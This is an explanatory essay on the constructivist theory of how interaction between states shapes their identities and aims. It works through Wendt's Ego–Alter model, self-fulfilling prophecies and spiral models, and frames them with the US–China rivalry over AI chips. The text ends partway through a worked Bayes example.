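# How Interaction Shapes State Intentions: The Constructivist Account and the US–China AI Race

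## Two views of what a state's intentions are

Constructivism is a school of thought in international relations, the study of how states deal with one another. Constructivists hold that what a state wants, and whether it trusts other states or is hostile to them, depends partly on how those states treat it and on the meanings they come to share. Most of their opponents assume that a state has its aims before it deals with others, who then have to work out what those aims are. This academic debate dates from around 1990, but it bears on the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). Many politicians and executives describe that rivalry as a race that one side must win. Critics answer that this description could help create the hostility it assumes, but whether they can be right depends on what kind of thing an intention is.

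Suppose that one state, A, restricts sales of advanced computer chips to another state, B, as the United States has done with China since 2022. Officials in B can take the restriction as evidence that A has always wanted to hold B down. If B responds by spending heavily on chip factories and military AI, officials in A can likewise take the spending as evidence of what B wanted from the start.

But the restriction may also have helped create B's hostility. Perhaps B had not firmly regarded A as an enemy before, and did not want A to be weaker. Afterwards its leaders have reason to see their country as under siege, and a country under siege wants things that a trading partner does not. The hostility that officials in A then find in B is real, but they helped cause it. Alexander Wendt (1995), in *Constructing International Politics*, described the military version of this sequence. States that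 arm themselves threaten others, who arm in turn, and the resulting distrust leads each side to define its interests selfishly. Reassurance, such as the Soviet Union offered in the late 1980s, pushes the relationship in the opposite direction.

Both accounts fit the same events. If B responds to a restriction with hostility, it may have been hostile all along, or the restriction may have made it so.

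### Plans, wants and identities

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements or protect them from each other. The term does not imply chaos. Under anarchy, states can fall into a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. In this way, two states that both want only to be left alone can arm against each other for decades.

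A state's intentions are what it plans to do, including what it would do if circumstances allowed. For example, a state too weak to seize a neighbour's territory may still intend to do so when it gets the chance. Scholars have used the word loosely. The first recommendation in *Understanding the Challenge of China's Rise*, a review of writing on the subject in English and Chinese, is that a theory of intentions should define them as distinct from motives, preferences, goals and grand strategy.

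An interest is what a state wants, as distinct from the means it chooses to get it. An identity is a state's understanding of who it is: a sovereign state, say, or the leader of the free world, or an imperial power, to take the examples in Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is What States Make of it*. (States do not literally want or understand anything, of course. The people and organisations that make them up do. Wendt defended the comparison of states with persons as common practice in the field, and called his own use of it merely suggestive.)

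In the chip example, B wants a reliable supply of chips and plans to buy them from A. After the restriction, B plans to build its own factories instead, but it still wants a reliable supply. Suppose officials in B also decide that A is more dangerous than they had thought, and raise the military budget. B is more afraid, but it still wants chips and safety. B's interests would change only if it came to want A's decline for its own sake, and went on wanting it after A had lifted the restriction and the danger had passed.

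These cases can look much alike from outside, since each can involve new factories, bigger budgets and angrier speeches. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt explained why with an old formula from the philosophy of action, that desire plus belief equals action. An observer who sees only the action cannot tell whether the desire or the belief has changed. Wendt also borrowed the political scientist Robert Powell's distinction between preferences over outcomes (what a state would like to happen) and preferences over strategies (how it would like to go about it). The ambitious constructivist claim concerns preferences over outcomes. Constructivists write mostly about identities and interests, and they connect these to intentions by arguing that a change in what a state wants eventually changes its plans.

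### Aims that exist before the encounter

Realists, who explain the conduct of states mainly by power and fear for survival under anarchy, have a simple and rather strong case. Nobody can directly observe the intentions of another country's leaders, and leaders who mean no harm today may change their minds or lose office to people who do. Sebastian Rosato (2014) argued in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour gives others a reliable basis for judging its intentions, and that competition will therefore remain the norm. Even if a state thinks another is quite likely harmless, it can still prepare for the possibility that it is not.

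Signalling theorists are more hopeful. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their models, each player has a type, a fixed private trait such as greedy or security-seeking, that the others try to infer. A security-seeking state wants safety and would not attack or exploit a rival it had no reason to fear. (Wendt's book uses "type identity" differently, to mean a category such as "democratic state".) Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe the hopeful position as the claim that benign states should always be able to find a cooperative signal that sacrifices enough to be believed without being too risky to send.

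A small calculation with invented numbers shows how that works. Officials in B begin at even odds that A is security-seeking. A then offers to let B's inspectors into its military AI laboratories. Say that a security-seeking A would make this offer half the time and a greedy A only one time in ten, because a greedy state would be exposing the very plans it hopes to use. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

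P(security-seeking, given the offer) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.25 / 0.30 ≈ 0.83

The offer raises B's probability that A is security-seeking from one half to about five sixths, because a security-seeking state would make the offer with probability 0.5 and a greedy state, which would lose more by making it, with probability 0.1. If a security-seeking A would restrict chips just as readily as a greedy one, since it too worries about what B's army might do with them, the restriction leaves the odds unchanged. Much realist pessimism rests on the belief that most of what states do resembles the restriction more than the offer.

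Realists and signalling theorists disagree about how much B can learn, but they agree that B is trying to learn which type of state A already is. In the calculation, only B's estimate of A changes, while B's own goals stay the same. Realists accept that intentions can change, and they worry about it, but in their theory being treated as an enemy does not give a state new interests. Wendt used the term "rationalism" for the shared assumption that interaction can change how states behave, while their identities and interests come from outside the theory.

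Treating a state's type as fixed is a convenient modelling choice that game theory does not require. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* also objects that rationalist work on reassurance leaves out the possibility that interaction between states changes their identities and domestic structures, and therefore their basic preferences. It presents a formal model of the security dilemma in which the preferences of the state sending the signal can change.

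### Aims that take shape between states

The idea that others help to make us who we are came into international relations from sociology and social psychology. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead argued in lectures published in 1934 as *Mind, Self and Society* that people acquire a self by learning to see themselves as others see them. In 1928, W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas wrote that situations people define as real have real consequences, a claim sociologists now call the Thomas theorem. For example, a man who wrongly believes his neighbour is a thief still locks his door, and the neighbour still notices. *The Social Construction of Reality*, published by Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann in 1966, describes how people come to experience arrangements they have made as hard facts that nobody made.

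Nicholas Onuf brought the word "constructivism" into international relations in 1989, in *World of Our Making*. Wendt's 1992 article, which clearly draws on the sociologists, made it famous. Wendt wrote that actors work out what they want as they work out what situation they are in, rather than carrying a "portfolio" of interests around with them. The end of the Cold War therefore left Washington and Moscow unsure of their interests, because each had defined itself partly by the threat from the other.

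Wendt was responding to Kenneth Waltz, the leading neorealist, who argued that anarchy by itself forces states to look after themselves and compete. Wendt replied that you cannot work out which states are enemies from anarchy and the number of weapons each state has. Canada and Cuba are in similar positions next to the United States, but American military power means something different to each. He later observed that 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones. On Wendt's account, without what they learn from dealing with each other, states have only an organisation that governs and a desire to survive. They discover or decide what survival requires, and whether their neighbours threaten it, by making gestures and interpreting those of other states.

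A realist might fairly object that the weapons example shows only that Americans have different beliefs about Britain and North Korea. Signalling theorists have never denied that beliefs matter. The example does not establish the further claim that treatment by others forms a state's interests.

Wendt conceded more to his opponents than the slogan in his title suggests, and constructivists of his kind claim only that interaction partly produces a state's aims. In 1992 he allowed that a first meeting between states might be so dangerous that only selfish identities survive it, in which case neorealists would be right to treat interests as constant. In the 1995 article he accepted all five assumptions that the realist John Mearsheimer had listed: that the international system is anarchic, and that states can attack one another, cannot be certain of each other's intentions, wish to survive and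 act rationally. He denied that these conditions produce power politics without some history of distrust. In the 1999 book he accepted that states have certain interests simply because they are states, and that domestic politics often does more than other countries to determine foreign policy.

In *When “Old” Constructivism Was New* (2024), Martha Finnemore and Wendt look back three decades to the school's beginnings. They say that neither of them set out to found a school and that many early constructivists had modest goals. Wendt had turned to Mead because a colleague thought his earlier work had too much structure and too little process. The collapse of the Soviet bloc greatly helped the school's reputation, but it surprised constructivists as much as everyone else. Finnemore and Wendt also insist that constructivism is a social theory, comparable to rational choice, rather than a theory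 of politics like realism. In their view, it explains nothing until somebody specifies which actors, ideas and setting are involved.

Two founders of constructivism gave this account on the occasion of a prize, so it may reflect some hindsight. They say, for instance, that constructivism has no clear normative agenda, and a few pages later that the name carries a certain optimism, because people can also take apart what they have built. Both claims may be true, and the second helps explain why critics keep finding a promise of peace in the theory.

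### Causes, and what makes a thing what it is

Much of the constructivist case also depends on the distinction between causal and constitutive effects. A cause is separate from its effect, comes before it, and is necessary for it to happen. In a constitutive effect, one thing makes another what it is. Wendt illustrated the difference with professors and students. If a professor marks harshly and a student responds by working harder, the marking caused the work. But her being a professor consists in her relation to students within a university, rather than resulting from something students did earlier. Without that relation, she would still know a lot of chemistry, but she would not be a professor.

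Enmity is a role, the part of a state's identity that exists only in relation to another state. B can own missiles on its own, but its enmity with A consists of what the two states expect of each other and how they act on those expectations. So when A's officials treat B as an enemy, and B's officials come to accept that role, the treatment is part of the enmity, roughly as teaching is part of being a professor.

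The claim that enmity consists in a relationship is close to true by definition, but it doesn't show that A's chip restriction gave B a desire to harm A that B would otherwise have lacked. That is a much bigger claim, a causal one about particular people at a particular time, and it could be false. Wendt distinguished constitutive claims, such as the first, from causal ones, and thought that interaction has effects of both kinds. He also held that constitutive claims have to be tested against evidence just as causal ones do, though he admitted that testing them may not be easy.

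Constructivism predicts neither peace nor conflict, since enemies share an understanding of their situation just as allies do. Wendt compared it in this respect with game theory, which can explain both cooperation and war, and added that a war no more disproves constructivism than a peace disproves realism. States cannot necessarily drop a hostile relationship whenever they like just because they made it themselves. When each side's expectations confirm the other's, the people involved may have very little freedom to act differently.

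If constructivism fits war and peace equally well, then neither outcome is evidence for it. The evidence has to come from the history of A and B's relationship, namely whether B had hostile aims before A began to treat it as an enemy, and whether B keeps those aims after A stops.

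## How treatment by others gives a state its role and its aims

Looking for that evidence requires knowing how A's treatment of B could shape B's aims. Wendt gave his fullest answer in *Social Theory of International Politics*, where he imagined two parties who meet for the first time with no ideas in common. He used the sociologists' names for them, Ego and Alter, Latin for "I" and "the other". Few if any states meet like that today, but Wendt chose the case because it shows how much each side's treatment of the other matters when they have no common understandings to rely on. He thought he could easily extend the model to states with a long history.

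### What each side brings to the meeting

Ego and Alter have needs before they interact, simply because they are states. Wendt listed four: physical security, autonomy, economic well-being and collective self-esteem, meaning that a state's members need to think well of it. A state will resist any role that conflicts with these needs. But because all states share them, they cannot explain why some pairs of states become enemies and others become friends.

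In Wendt's account, each side draws on the ideas it already has about itself to choose a role, a step called role-taking. In a first encounter, one side might present itself as a conqueror, an explorer, a trader or a missionary. States that already know each other have less choice, because each expects the other to play a certain role. Wendt remarked that he could in theory walk into his classroom and take the role of opera singer, but that doing so would have consequences for him.

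When Ego chooses a role, it also assigns one to Alter, because a conqueror, say, needs someone to conquer. In 1963 the sociologists Eugene Weinstein and Paul Deutschberger called this altercasting, which means treating another party as if it already had a role and so pushing it towards that role. A shop assistant who follows a teenager from shelf to shelf, for example, makes it hard for the teenager to behave like an ordinary customer. Altercasting does not always work. Columbus treated the people he met in the Caribbean as savages whom Christianity had to save. They rejected that role, and Wendt noted that force eventually decided which role each side had.

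### A hostile opening and a restrained one

Wendt divided a social act into four scenes. Ego acts, Alter interprets the act, Alter responds, and Ego interprets the response, after which the cycle repeats. Suppose Ego is a seafaring kingdom and Alter is a city republic on the far side of an ocean that nobody has crossed. Alter's people fish, trade along their own coast, and keep a small militia against pirates. Then six of Ego's ships appear.

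The admiral lands soldiers on an island in the mouth of the harbour and starts to build a fort without asking anyone. He has taken the role of conqueror and cast Alter as an obstacle. He has learned nothing about Alter yet and is acting on ideas he brought from home, perhaps formed on an earlier voyage when strangers killed a landing party. The absence of any authority above the two states allows him to build the fort but does not force him to, since he could have asked for an anchorage instead.

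Alter's council must then interpret the fort. The builders may intend to take the city, or they may be frightened or unaware that the island belongs to anybody. The councillors first assume they are pirates, because that is what they know armed strangers to be. But pirates raid and leave, and these men are laying stone foundations. Wendt called such evidence dissonant information because it does not fit the observer's initial ideas. The councillors could ignore it, at some risk to the city. Instead, they conclude that the strangers mean to stay and do not care what Alter wants. If the last ship to arrive had carried shipwrecked merchants, the councillors might have taken the same walls for a shelter.

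In the third scene, the council sends the militia to cut the fort off from fresh water. This shows Ego's men that Alter will resist and that its people regard them as invaders. The council could instead have offered to lease them the island, which would have given Ego the role of a tenant.

The admiral expected hostile natives, so he takes the blockade as confirmation that he was right. One of his officers might point out that nobody had threatened them before the fort went up. If the admiral listened, he could begin the second round with an apology and a request for water.

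He does not listen, and opens the second round by firing his guns on the waterfront. The council interprets this much faster than it did the fort, and the councillors who thought the strangers might be frightened now keep quiet. Alter's people melt down bells for cannon and burn two ships at anchor. The admiral takes this for treachery and sends home for more soldiers. Each side now knows that they are enemies, and knows that the other knows it. They did not share this knowledge when the ships arrived. Ego's king might still decide that the expedition costs too much and recall it, but Alter's people would still hold their grudge and have their cannon.

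Suppose the same admiral, with the same ships and guns, anchors outside the harbour and sends in an unarmed boat with samples of cloth. He presents Ego as a trader and, by waiting, casts Alter as the owner of the harbour. The councillors again think of pirates, who sometimes pose as merchants. But a pirate would hardly give the city a day's warning, so the admiral's restraint is the dissonant information this time. The councillors might take it for weakness and seize the boat. Wendt allowed that some states will treat a restrained opponent as a sucker, and he suggested Hitler's reaction to the Munich agreement of 1938 as an example.

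Suppose instead that the council offers a beach outside the walls and posts militia on the dunes above it. This casts Ego as both a customer and a suspect. The admiral could take offence at the militia, but he decides he would have done the same.

In the second round, the admiral lands fewer men than the council allowed and leaves their muskets on board. The councillors see that the first landing did the city no harm. They might suspect a trick, but they withdraw half the militia, and the admiral learns that restraint brings concessions. When the merchants quarrel over weights, they agree to use Alter's scales. None of this proves that Ego's king has no designs on the city, and a realist would say that the council can never be sure. Mikhail Gorbachev showed similar restraint toward the United States in the late 1980s, though the Americans already had firm ideas about the Soviet Union.

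Wendt called this pattern a self-fulfilling prophecy, and other scholars have modelled it formally. He also wrote that how Ego and Alter first represent themselves will determine the logic of what follows. That seems too strong for his own model, in which each side can reinterpret the other's conduct in every round. The opening made some later choices easier and others harder, but the hostile version still required an admiral to ignore his officer, and the restrained version still depended on a council choosing not to seize the boat.

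### From new means to new aims

At the end of the hostile version, Alter's people own cannon and fear Ego. They still want to fish, trade and be safe, as they did before the ships came, but they have learned that they now need cannon to do so. Wendt called this simple learning, a term he took from the political scientist Joseph Nye. In simple learning, new information changes how an actor pursues its aims, while in complex learning the aims themselves change. Alter would have undergone complex learning if, 20 years later, its citizens thought of themselves as a nation of fighters and wanted to sink Ego's navy, even with a treaty in force and no ship in sight.

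Alter should move from simple to complex learning through reflected appraisal, in which an actor comes to see itself as it thinks others see it. Alter's people form an impression of how Ego sees them from how Ego treats them. To predict what Ego will do next, they have to look at themselves from Ego's perspective. Over time, they adopt part of that view as their own, at first perhaps because it is useful to play the part, and later because they believe it. Game theorists accept everything except the last step. A chess player also looks at the board from the opponent's side, but without sympathy. Wendt stressed that enemies take each other's perspective just as much as friends do.

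Wendt passed over a difficulty here rather quickly. In the hostile version, the admiral treated Alter as an object in his way. If Alter's people had simply adopted that view of themselves, they would have concluded that they had no rights and stood aside. Wendt argues that they instead become selfish in turn and treat Ego as Ego treated them, because giving in would threaten their basic needs. But then the need for security explains their response, and a realist can explain the cannon without mentioning anybody's view of themselves. Reflected appraisal matters more later, when Ego has begun to treat Alter as a dangerous enemy and Alter's people find that the description fits them, or even flatters them.

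Wendt did not say how many rounds this takes, or how an observer could tell that it had happened. He regarded it as a question for research in each case. He accepted that interaction sometimes leaves aims unchanged, but argued that even then it helps to keep them in place. In the restrained version, Alter's people remain traders partly because each landing confirms that they are traders. This may well be true, but a theory that covers both change and the lack of it is hard to prove wrong. In *To the Pacific?*, a review of a book of essays by Wendt and his critics, Keeley observes that Wendt deliberately offered no detailed set of hypotheses for testing. Suganami (2002), in *On Wendt's philosophy*, rejected much of the philosophy behind the model, but found Wendt's hypotheses about how states come to identify with each other plausible enough to deserve historical case studies.

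A state can also acquire new aims by imitating other states, even if they haven't treated it in any particular way. Suppose Ego's ships never visit a second republic further up the coast. Its leaders see that Ego took an island and kept it, and they decide that serious states build fleets and take islands. States may copy others for their wealth and power or for their prestige, and what counts as success varies over time. Wendt noted that conquest once brought glory but now makes a state a pariah. Imitation can spread a new idea of what a state should be through many countries within a generation. Wendt thought it largely explained why so many former communist and developing countries had adopted Western institutions.

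Imitation makes it harder to blame A for B's ambitions. If B's leaders want military supremacy because the most successful state they know of has it, they might have wanted it even if A had treated B kindly.

### Who can afford not to learn

In the story, neither side could dictate to the other. If Ego had sent 60 ships instead of six, the city would probably have fallen, and its people would have had to learn to behave as subjects without the admiral having to learn anything about them. The political scientist Karl Deutsch described power as the ability to afford not to learn, and Wendt built this into his model. Each side tries to get the other to accept its view of the situation by rewarding conduct that fits the view and punishing conduct that does not. The side that can reward and punish more will usually get its view accepted, even if that view was mistaken at the start.

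What counts as power depends on what the two sides are doing. Ego's guns are very useful if it wants to conquer Alter, but they do little to make Alter's people want Ego's cloth. Similarly, Wendt wrote, nuclear weapons may be of little use to a state that wants others to deal with it as a trader. Alter's people will also care more about how they look to a state they depend on than to one they can ignore.

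The model therefore predicts that hostile treatment will most change the self-image of weaker and more dependent states. It also implies that a powerful government can misjudge a weaker one for a long time, because the weaker one suffers the consequences. Wendt did not develop this point much. Suganami was troubled that Wendt's account of how states come to identify with each other largely leaves out the inequality of power between them.

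### Enemies, rivals and friends

The roles described so far belong to a single pair of states. Wendt argued that when enough states treat each other the same way, they pass a tipping point and begin to regard the role as a fact of international life. Ego's next admiral then builds a fort wherever he lands, because he assumes that admirals normally do so. Wendt described three cultures of this kind, each named after a philosopher and each with one main role.

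In a Hobbesian culture, states treat each other as enemies. Wendt defined an enemy narrowly as a state that others believe will not accept their right to exist as free states and will not willingly limit its violence towards them. Leaders who face an enemy assume the worst, watch its weapons closely and prepare to strike first, even if they would prefer to be left alone. Most roles pair with a different one, as teacher does with student, but enemies have the same role towards each other. A state that responds to an enemy in this way therefore soon looks like an enemy too.

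States in a Lockean culture are rivals. They accept each other's right to exist, but may still fight over territory or advantage. Wendt thought this culture had dominated the modern system of states for about three centuries. He cited one count that put the number of independent political units at some 600,000 in 1000 BC and about 200 today. Yet states now hardly ever disappear, and even one as small as Monaco is doing well. Realists can answer that states are hard to destroy, but Wendt replied that this does not explain how weak states survive among strong ones. He cited the sociologist David Strang's finding that, since 1415, states that Europeans recognised as sovereign have survived much more often than those they did not. This suggests that recognition helps states survive, although Europeans may have been readier to recognise states that were hard to conquer.

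In a Kantian culture, the main role is that of friend. Friends settle their disputes without war or the threat of it, and help each other if an outsider attacks. Allies do much the same, but expect the arrangement to end. Wendt observed that the United States, despite its overwhelming military power, did not consider using force against Canada in their disputes over fishing, trade and the environment.

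A culture also affects how much damage a single aggressive state can do. Wendt argued in 1995 that aggressors prosper where peaceful states are divided or naive. Peaceful states that trust one another are more likely to act together, as they did in the Gulf War of 1991.

The roles help explain Wendt's contrast between British and North Korean nuclear weapons, since Britain is a friend of the United States and North Korea is not. Officials believe they already know that an enemy means harm, so they study its weapons to work out when it will attack. They have no reason to do this with a friend. If Britain and the United States became enemies, the British arsenal would alarm Americans even if it stayed the same size. But that would be a change in what Americans believe. To show that a role can also change what a state wants, Wendt needed to explain how deeply a state can internalize it.

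### How deeply a role sinks in

Wendt distinguished three degrees to which a state can internalize a role, depending on why it plays that role. Others may force it to, it may find that the role serves its interests, or its people may come to regard the role as legitimate. A state can internalize any role to any of these degrees.

| Role | Coercion | Self-interest | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | The state fights because others attack it, and would stop if they did | Its leaders arm and strike early because they think that is how states get by | Its people value the struggle and need an opponent |
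| Rival | Iraq gave up Kuwait in 1991 because a coalition drove it out | Its leaders respect borders because this helps trade and security | Its leaders do not think of taking a weak neighbour's land |
| Friend | It keeps the peace because a nuclear war would ruin it | It helps its friends while the benefits exceed the costs | Its people count a friend's security as part of their own |

Wendt himself argues that a role gives a state new interests only when its people accept the role as legitimate. A state that arms under coercion or out of self-interest acts differently, and is probably more afraid, but it wants what it wanted before. The cannon on Alter's waterfront are therefore not evidence for the ambitious constructivist claim. Supporting that claim would require evidence that Alter's people kept the role of enemy after it had stopped being necessary or useful.

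Wendt's main example of legitimacy was the Bahamas, which the United States could easily conquer. He accepted that conquest would probably not benefit the United States, since it would damage the country's reputation and trade already brings most of the benefits. But he doubted that anyone in Washington had ever made that calculation, because he thought American officials had absorbed the rule against conquest so thoroughly that the idea did not occur to them. One could reply that people rarely make such calculations when the answer is obvious. Such ideas can also occur to American leaders. In January 2025, Donald Trump, then president-elect, declined to rule out force to gain control of Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark, which is a NATO ally.

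It is harder to see how people could regard enmity as legitimate, because an enemy is supposed to destroy the state whose hostility makes it an enemy. Wendt answered that wanting to conquer a neighbour differs from wanting to have it as an enemy. Victory would satisfy Alter's people if they only wanted Ego's land, but if they have come to value the struggle, they need Ego to survive. Without Ego, their soldiers would lose their glory, their gunsmiths their orders and everyone else some of their sense of who they are. Wendt added that people can come to value enmity in this way only where neither side can destroy the other.

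Wendt also believed that states are more likely to move from enmity towards friendship than to slide back, but his model does not really support this. He held that the more deeply people have absorbed a role, the harder it is to change, and this applies to enemies as much as to friends. Keeley finds no theoretical or empirical basis in the book for predicting how one culture will give way to another.

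### Selves that existed before the meeting

Naeem Inayatullah and David Blaney objected in 1995 that the first encounter in Wendt's 1992 article starts too late. They argued that Alter must be curious about Ego, or afraid of it, before its people will try to interpret anything, and that those feelings must come from somewhere. They thought Wendt had tacitly assumed the realists' motive of self-protection. E-IR's *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'*, a student essay, quotes their view that each culture arrives with images of itself and others "prefigured by myths, texts, and traditions".

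In the 1999 book Wendt accepted much of this. He wrote that the two sides no doubt formed their ideas about themselves in earlier dealings with others, and that he left those dealings out to keep the model simple. That is reasonable, but it leaves out part of the explanation. In the invented story, the council's memory of pirates affected Alter's response about as much as the fort did, and the admiral's memory of an earlier voyage may explain why he built the fort. The more these memories explain, the less is left for Ego's treatment of Alter to explain. That treatment can still explain something, since both versions of the story began with the same memories. Only historical evidence can show how much it explains in real cases.

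Relational theorists go further than Wendt and argue that relations come before the states that have them. In *Relations Before States* (1999), Patrick Thaddeus Jackson and Daniel Nexon argued that most theories of international relations start with finished things, usually states, and then explain how they affect each other. They proposed starting with the processes and ties out of which people make and maintain states. On this view, Wendt still grants states too much identity of their own, because he lets interaction form a state's roles but takes the state itself as given.

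The Chinese scholar Qin Yaqing reached a similar position from Confucian thought in *A Relational Theory of World Politics* (2018). Qin argues that an actor has no identity apart from its relations, and that it has many of them at once. He would probably find the meeting of Ego and Alter artificial, because in his theory two actors never meet in isolation from their other relations. Alter's council would also consider how its answer to Ego would affect its standing with the towns along its own coast.

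In reply to this kind of argument, Wendt agreed that a state has to draw a boundary between itself and others, so even its most basic identity depends on some difference from them. But he thought the point became trivial if it meant that everything depends on everything else. He argued, in effect, that although my body differs from yours, your body does not make mine what it is. He held that a state likewise has a corporate identity, a sense of itself as one organisation with a memory, which does not depend on any particular neighbour.

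Suganami criticises Wendt from the opposite direction, arguing that he differs from the rationalists only in degree because he concedes that states exist as separate individuals before they interact. That seems right, and the concession may be an advantage when asking whether hostile treatment creates hostile aims. State A's conduct can have changed state B only if B existed beforehand and could have turned out differently. If B had no identity apart from its relations, it would be difficult even to say what A had changed.

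### Politics at home

In the story, "the council" decided as if it were one person. A real council would have included merchants who wanted cloth, officers who wanted a bigger militia and candidates who wanted an issue to campaign on. In *Constructivism and identity*, Zehfuss (2001) argues that Wendt's constructivism needs the concept of identity but that the concept also threatens to undermine it. People within a state constantly dispute and restate what their country is, so a theory cannot easily treat the state's identity as a single, stable thing that others act on. She uses the case of Germany, where the decision to send soldiers abroad again required a complicated change in how Germans understood their country. In the debates of the 1990s, some Germans thought the Nazi past forbade such missions, while others thought it demanded them.

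According to Keeley, Wendt replied that he was writing a theory of the system of states and did not claim to explain any one state's foreign policy. He called treating the state as self-organising a "place-holder" and had no objection to others studying what goes on inside the state.

This is a fair defence of the book, but it does not help anyone who wants to know whether A's hostility changed B's aims, because domestic politics is the main rival explanation. Suppose Alter's officers win the next election and announce that Ego must be destroyed. The fort may have turned ordinary voters against Ego, which is roughly what Wendt had in mind. Or it may have brought to power men who had wanted a war for years, in which case the state has a new aim although nobody in it has changed their mind. Or perhaps the officers won because of a bad harvest and would have won without the fort. Telling these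 cases apart requires knowing what the officers and the voters wanted before the ships arrived.

### Whether a state has a self

Reflected appraisal comes from Mead's account of how people acquire a self, and it is not obvious that a state has one. Wendt thought that states are real actors with intentions. He argued that someone who said on 21 June 1941 that the German state intended to invade the Soviet Union the next day would have correctly predicted what millions of people were about to do. In his view, it would be a miracle if the idea of state intentions predicted behavior so well but referred to nothing real.

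Suganami accepts that states exist, but calls the idea that they are intentional agents a useful fiction. The fiction is useful when a state is highly effective, as Nazi Germany was when it carried out Hitler's decision to invade. Most states are usually less effective than that. Wendt admitted that states are less unified than people, and that one part of a government often doesn't know what another is doing. He also acknowledged serious doubts among scholars about whether theories of learning apply to organisations. According to Keeley, Wendt later moved towards a stronger claim that the state is a person, which he tried to support with a quantum theory of consciousness and presented as a high-risk bet.

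The model does not need that claim. In the 1999 book, Wendt held that a state's idea of itself is a kind of shared knowledge that its members do not all have to believe, as long as they accept an obligation to act on it. An official in Alter may privately think that the talk of a fortress nation is nonsense and still draw up the budget for the walls. Wendt pointed out that states even have an advantage over people here, because they write down much of what they think and argue about the rest in public.

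A historian could therefore look for complex learning in Alter's laws, its military plans and the history its schools teach, and check whether these survive a change of government. If a new council drops the idea of Alter as a fortress nation within a month, the old councillors held that idea but it never became part of the state's identity.

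## How a mistaken belief in hostility can become true

The admiral in the story expected the natives to be hostile, and after two rounds they were. The American sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He explained it with an invented bank that has plenty of cash and could stay in business for years. One Wednesday in 1932, a rumour goes round that the bank cannot pay its depositors. Some of them queue to withdraw their money, others see the queue, take fright and join it, and by the end of Thursday the bank really cannot pay.

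Merton's definition has three conditions: people believe something false about their situation, the belief changes what they do, and their actions make it true. Diplomats, like bank depositors, can affect what they predict, whereas an astronomer who predicts the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. Merton also described two nations whose representatives believe that war between them is inevitable. Each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. The people who predicted the war can then cite it as proof that they were right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error".

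*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) defines the term more narrowly. In what Biggs calls reactive conflict, X attacks Y because X believes Y is aggressive, and Y attacks back in response. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if Y would have behaved differently had X believed something else. Biggs adds that at least one of the parties must wrongly think that X's belief simply reflected what Y was like. British drivers keep to the left because they expect everyone else to, but they know that this is the reason, so Biggs does not count their behavior as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

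Biggs also sees a problem with requiring that the belief be false at first. If police attack an unruly crowd and it fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" peaceful beforehand. He suggests asking instead whether people would have gone home if the police had shown restraint. The same problem arises with Alter, whose people had no opinion of Ego before the ships came. They did not want to harm Ego then, but they were not Ego's friends either.

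The belief must also cause the conduct. Merton described white Americans who thought black people less able, spent little on their schooling, and then pointed to the results as evidence. Biggs suspects that the belief mostly served to justify hatred and fear. If so, whites who gave it up would still not have paid for better schools. Similarly, a government may order missiles mainly because the factory provides jobs. The order may still turn a neighbour hostile, but the government's beliefs about the neighbour would have contributed little to that result.

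### Four results of hostile treatment

When officials in Ego call Alter hostile, they may mean that Alter will arm against Ego or that Alter wants to harm Ego. Both beliefs can start out false, but they come true in different ways.

Hostile treatment may change how Alter acts without changing what it wants. Merton's best evidence is of this kind. American unions kept out black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of black workers who were jobless and barred from unions took work from employers whose staff were on strike. In industries where unions later admitted them, strikebreaking by black workers virtually disappeared. Merton reasonably concluded that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking. But the same evidence suggests the workers' aims had hardly changed, since they had wanted jobs all along.

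Alter may also become more afraid while its aims stay the same.

Or Alter may come to want something different, such as Ego's ruin. Its people may also come to see themselves differently, through reflected appraisal. Constructivists expect these two changes to go together because they think a state's idea of who it is shapes what it wants. But one can happen without the other. For example, people may come to think of their country as a fortress and still want only to stay inside it.

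Only a change in what Alter wants or how it sees itself supports the constructivist claim, because realists and signalling theorists can explain fairly well why Alter might arm or grow more afraid without such a change.

### Spirals in which nobody's aims change

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, set out the spiral model in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In a spiral, each side escalates in response to the other, and each grows more certain that the other is hostile. Jervis attributed much of this to errors of judgement. Leaders who know they mean no harm find it hard to believe that anyone could think otherwise.

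Jervis (1978) gives an example in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that if the German fleet became superior, Germany could conquer Britain. Germany ran no such risk, he said, because no naval victory could bring the British closer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that Germany had built its fleet as a weapon against Britain. But he added that the British often overlooked their own navy's ability to seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade, a danger the Germans knew very well.

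Jervis compared states in a security dilemma to the hunters in a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Together they can trap a stag and all eat well, but if one of them leaves his post to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers his share of the stag to a rabbit, so he deserts only if he suspects that somebody else will. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates, so players cheat for gain as well as out of fear.

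Officials may suspect a rival so strongly that they do not consider mutual restraint. In 1903, a British army memorandum compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build one.

In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), Andrew Kydd, another American political scientist, modelled an arms race between states that are unsure of each other's motives. He showed that spirals can occur even if states reason perfectly well, because one state's build-up can still make others more afraid.

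Suppose Ego has armed against a third country. Alter notices and arms too. Until now, Ego has given a 0.3 chance that Alter is greedy and a 0.7 chance that it is security-seeking. A greedy state would arm with probability 0.9. A security-seeking one would arm with probability 0.6, because Ego's new weapons have frightened it. By Bayes' rule:

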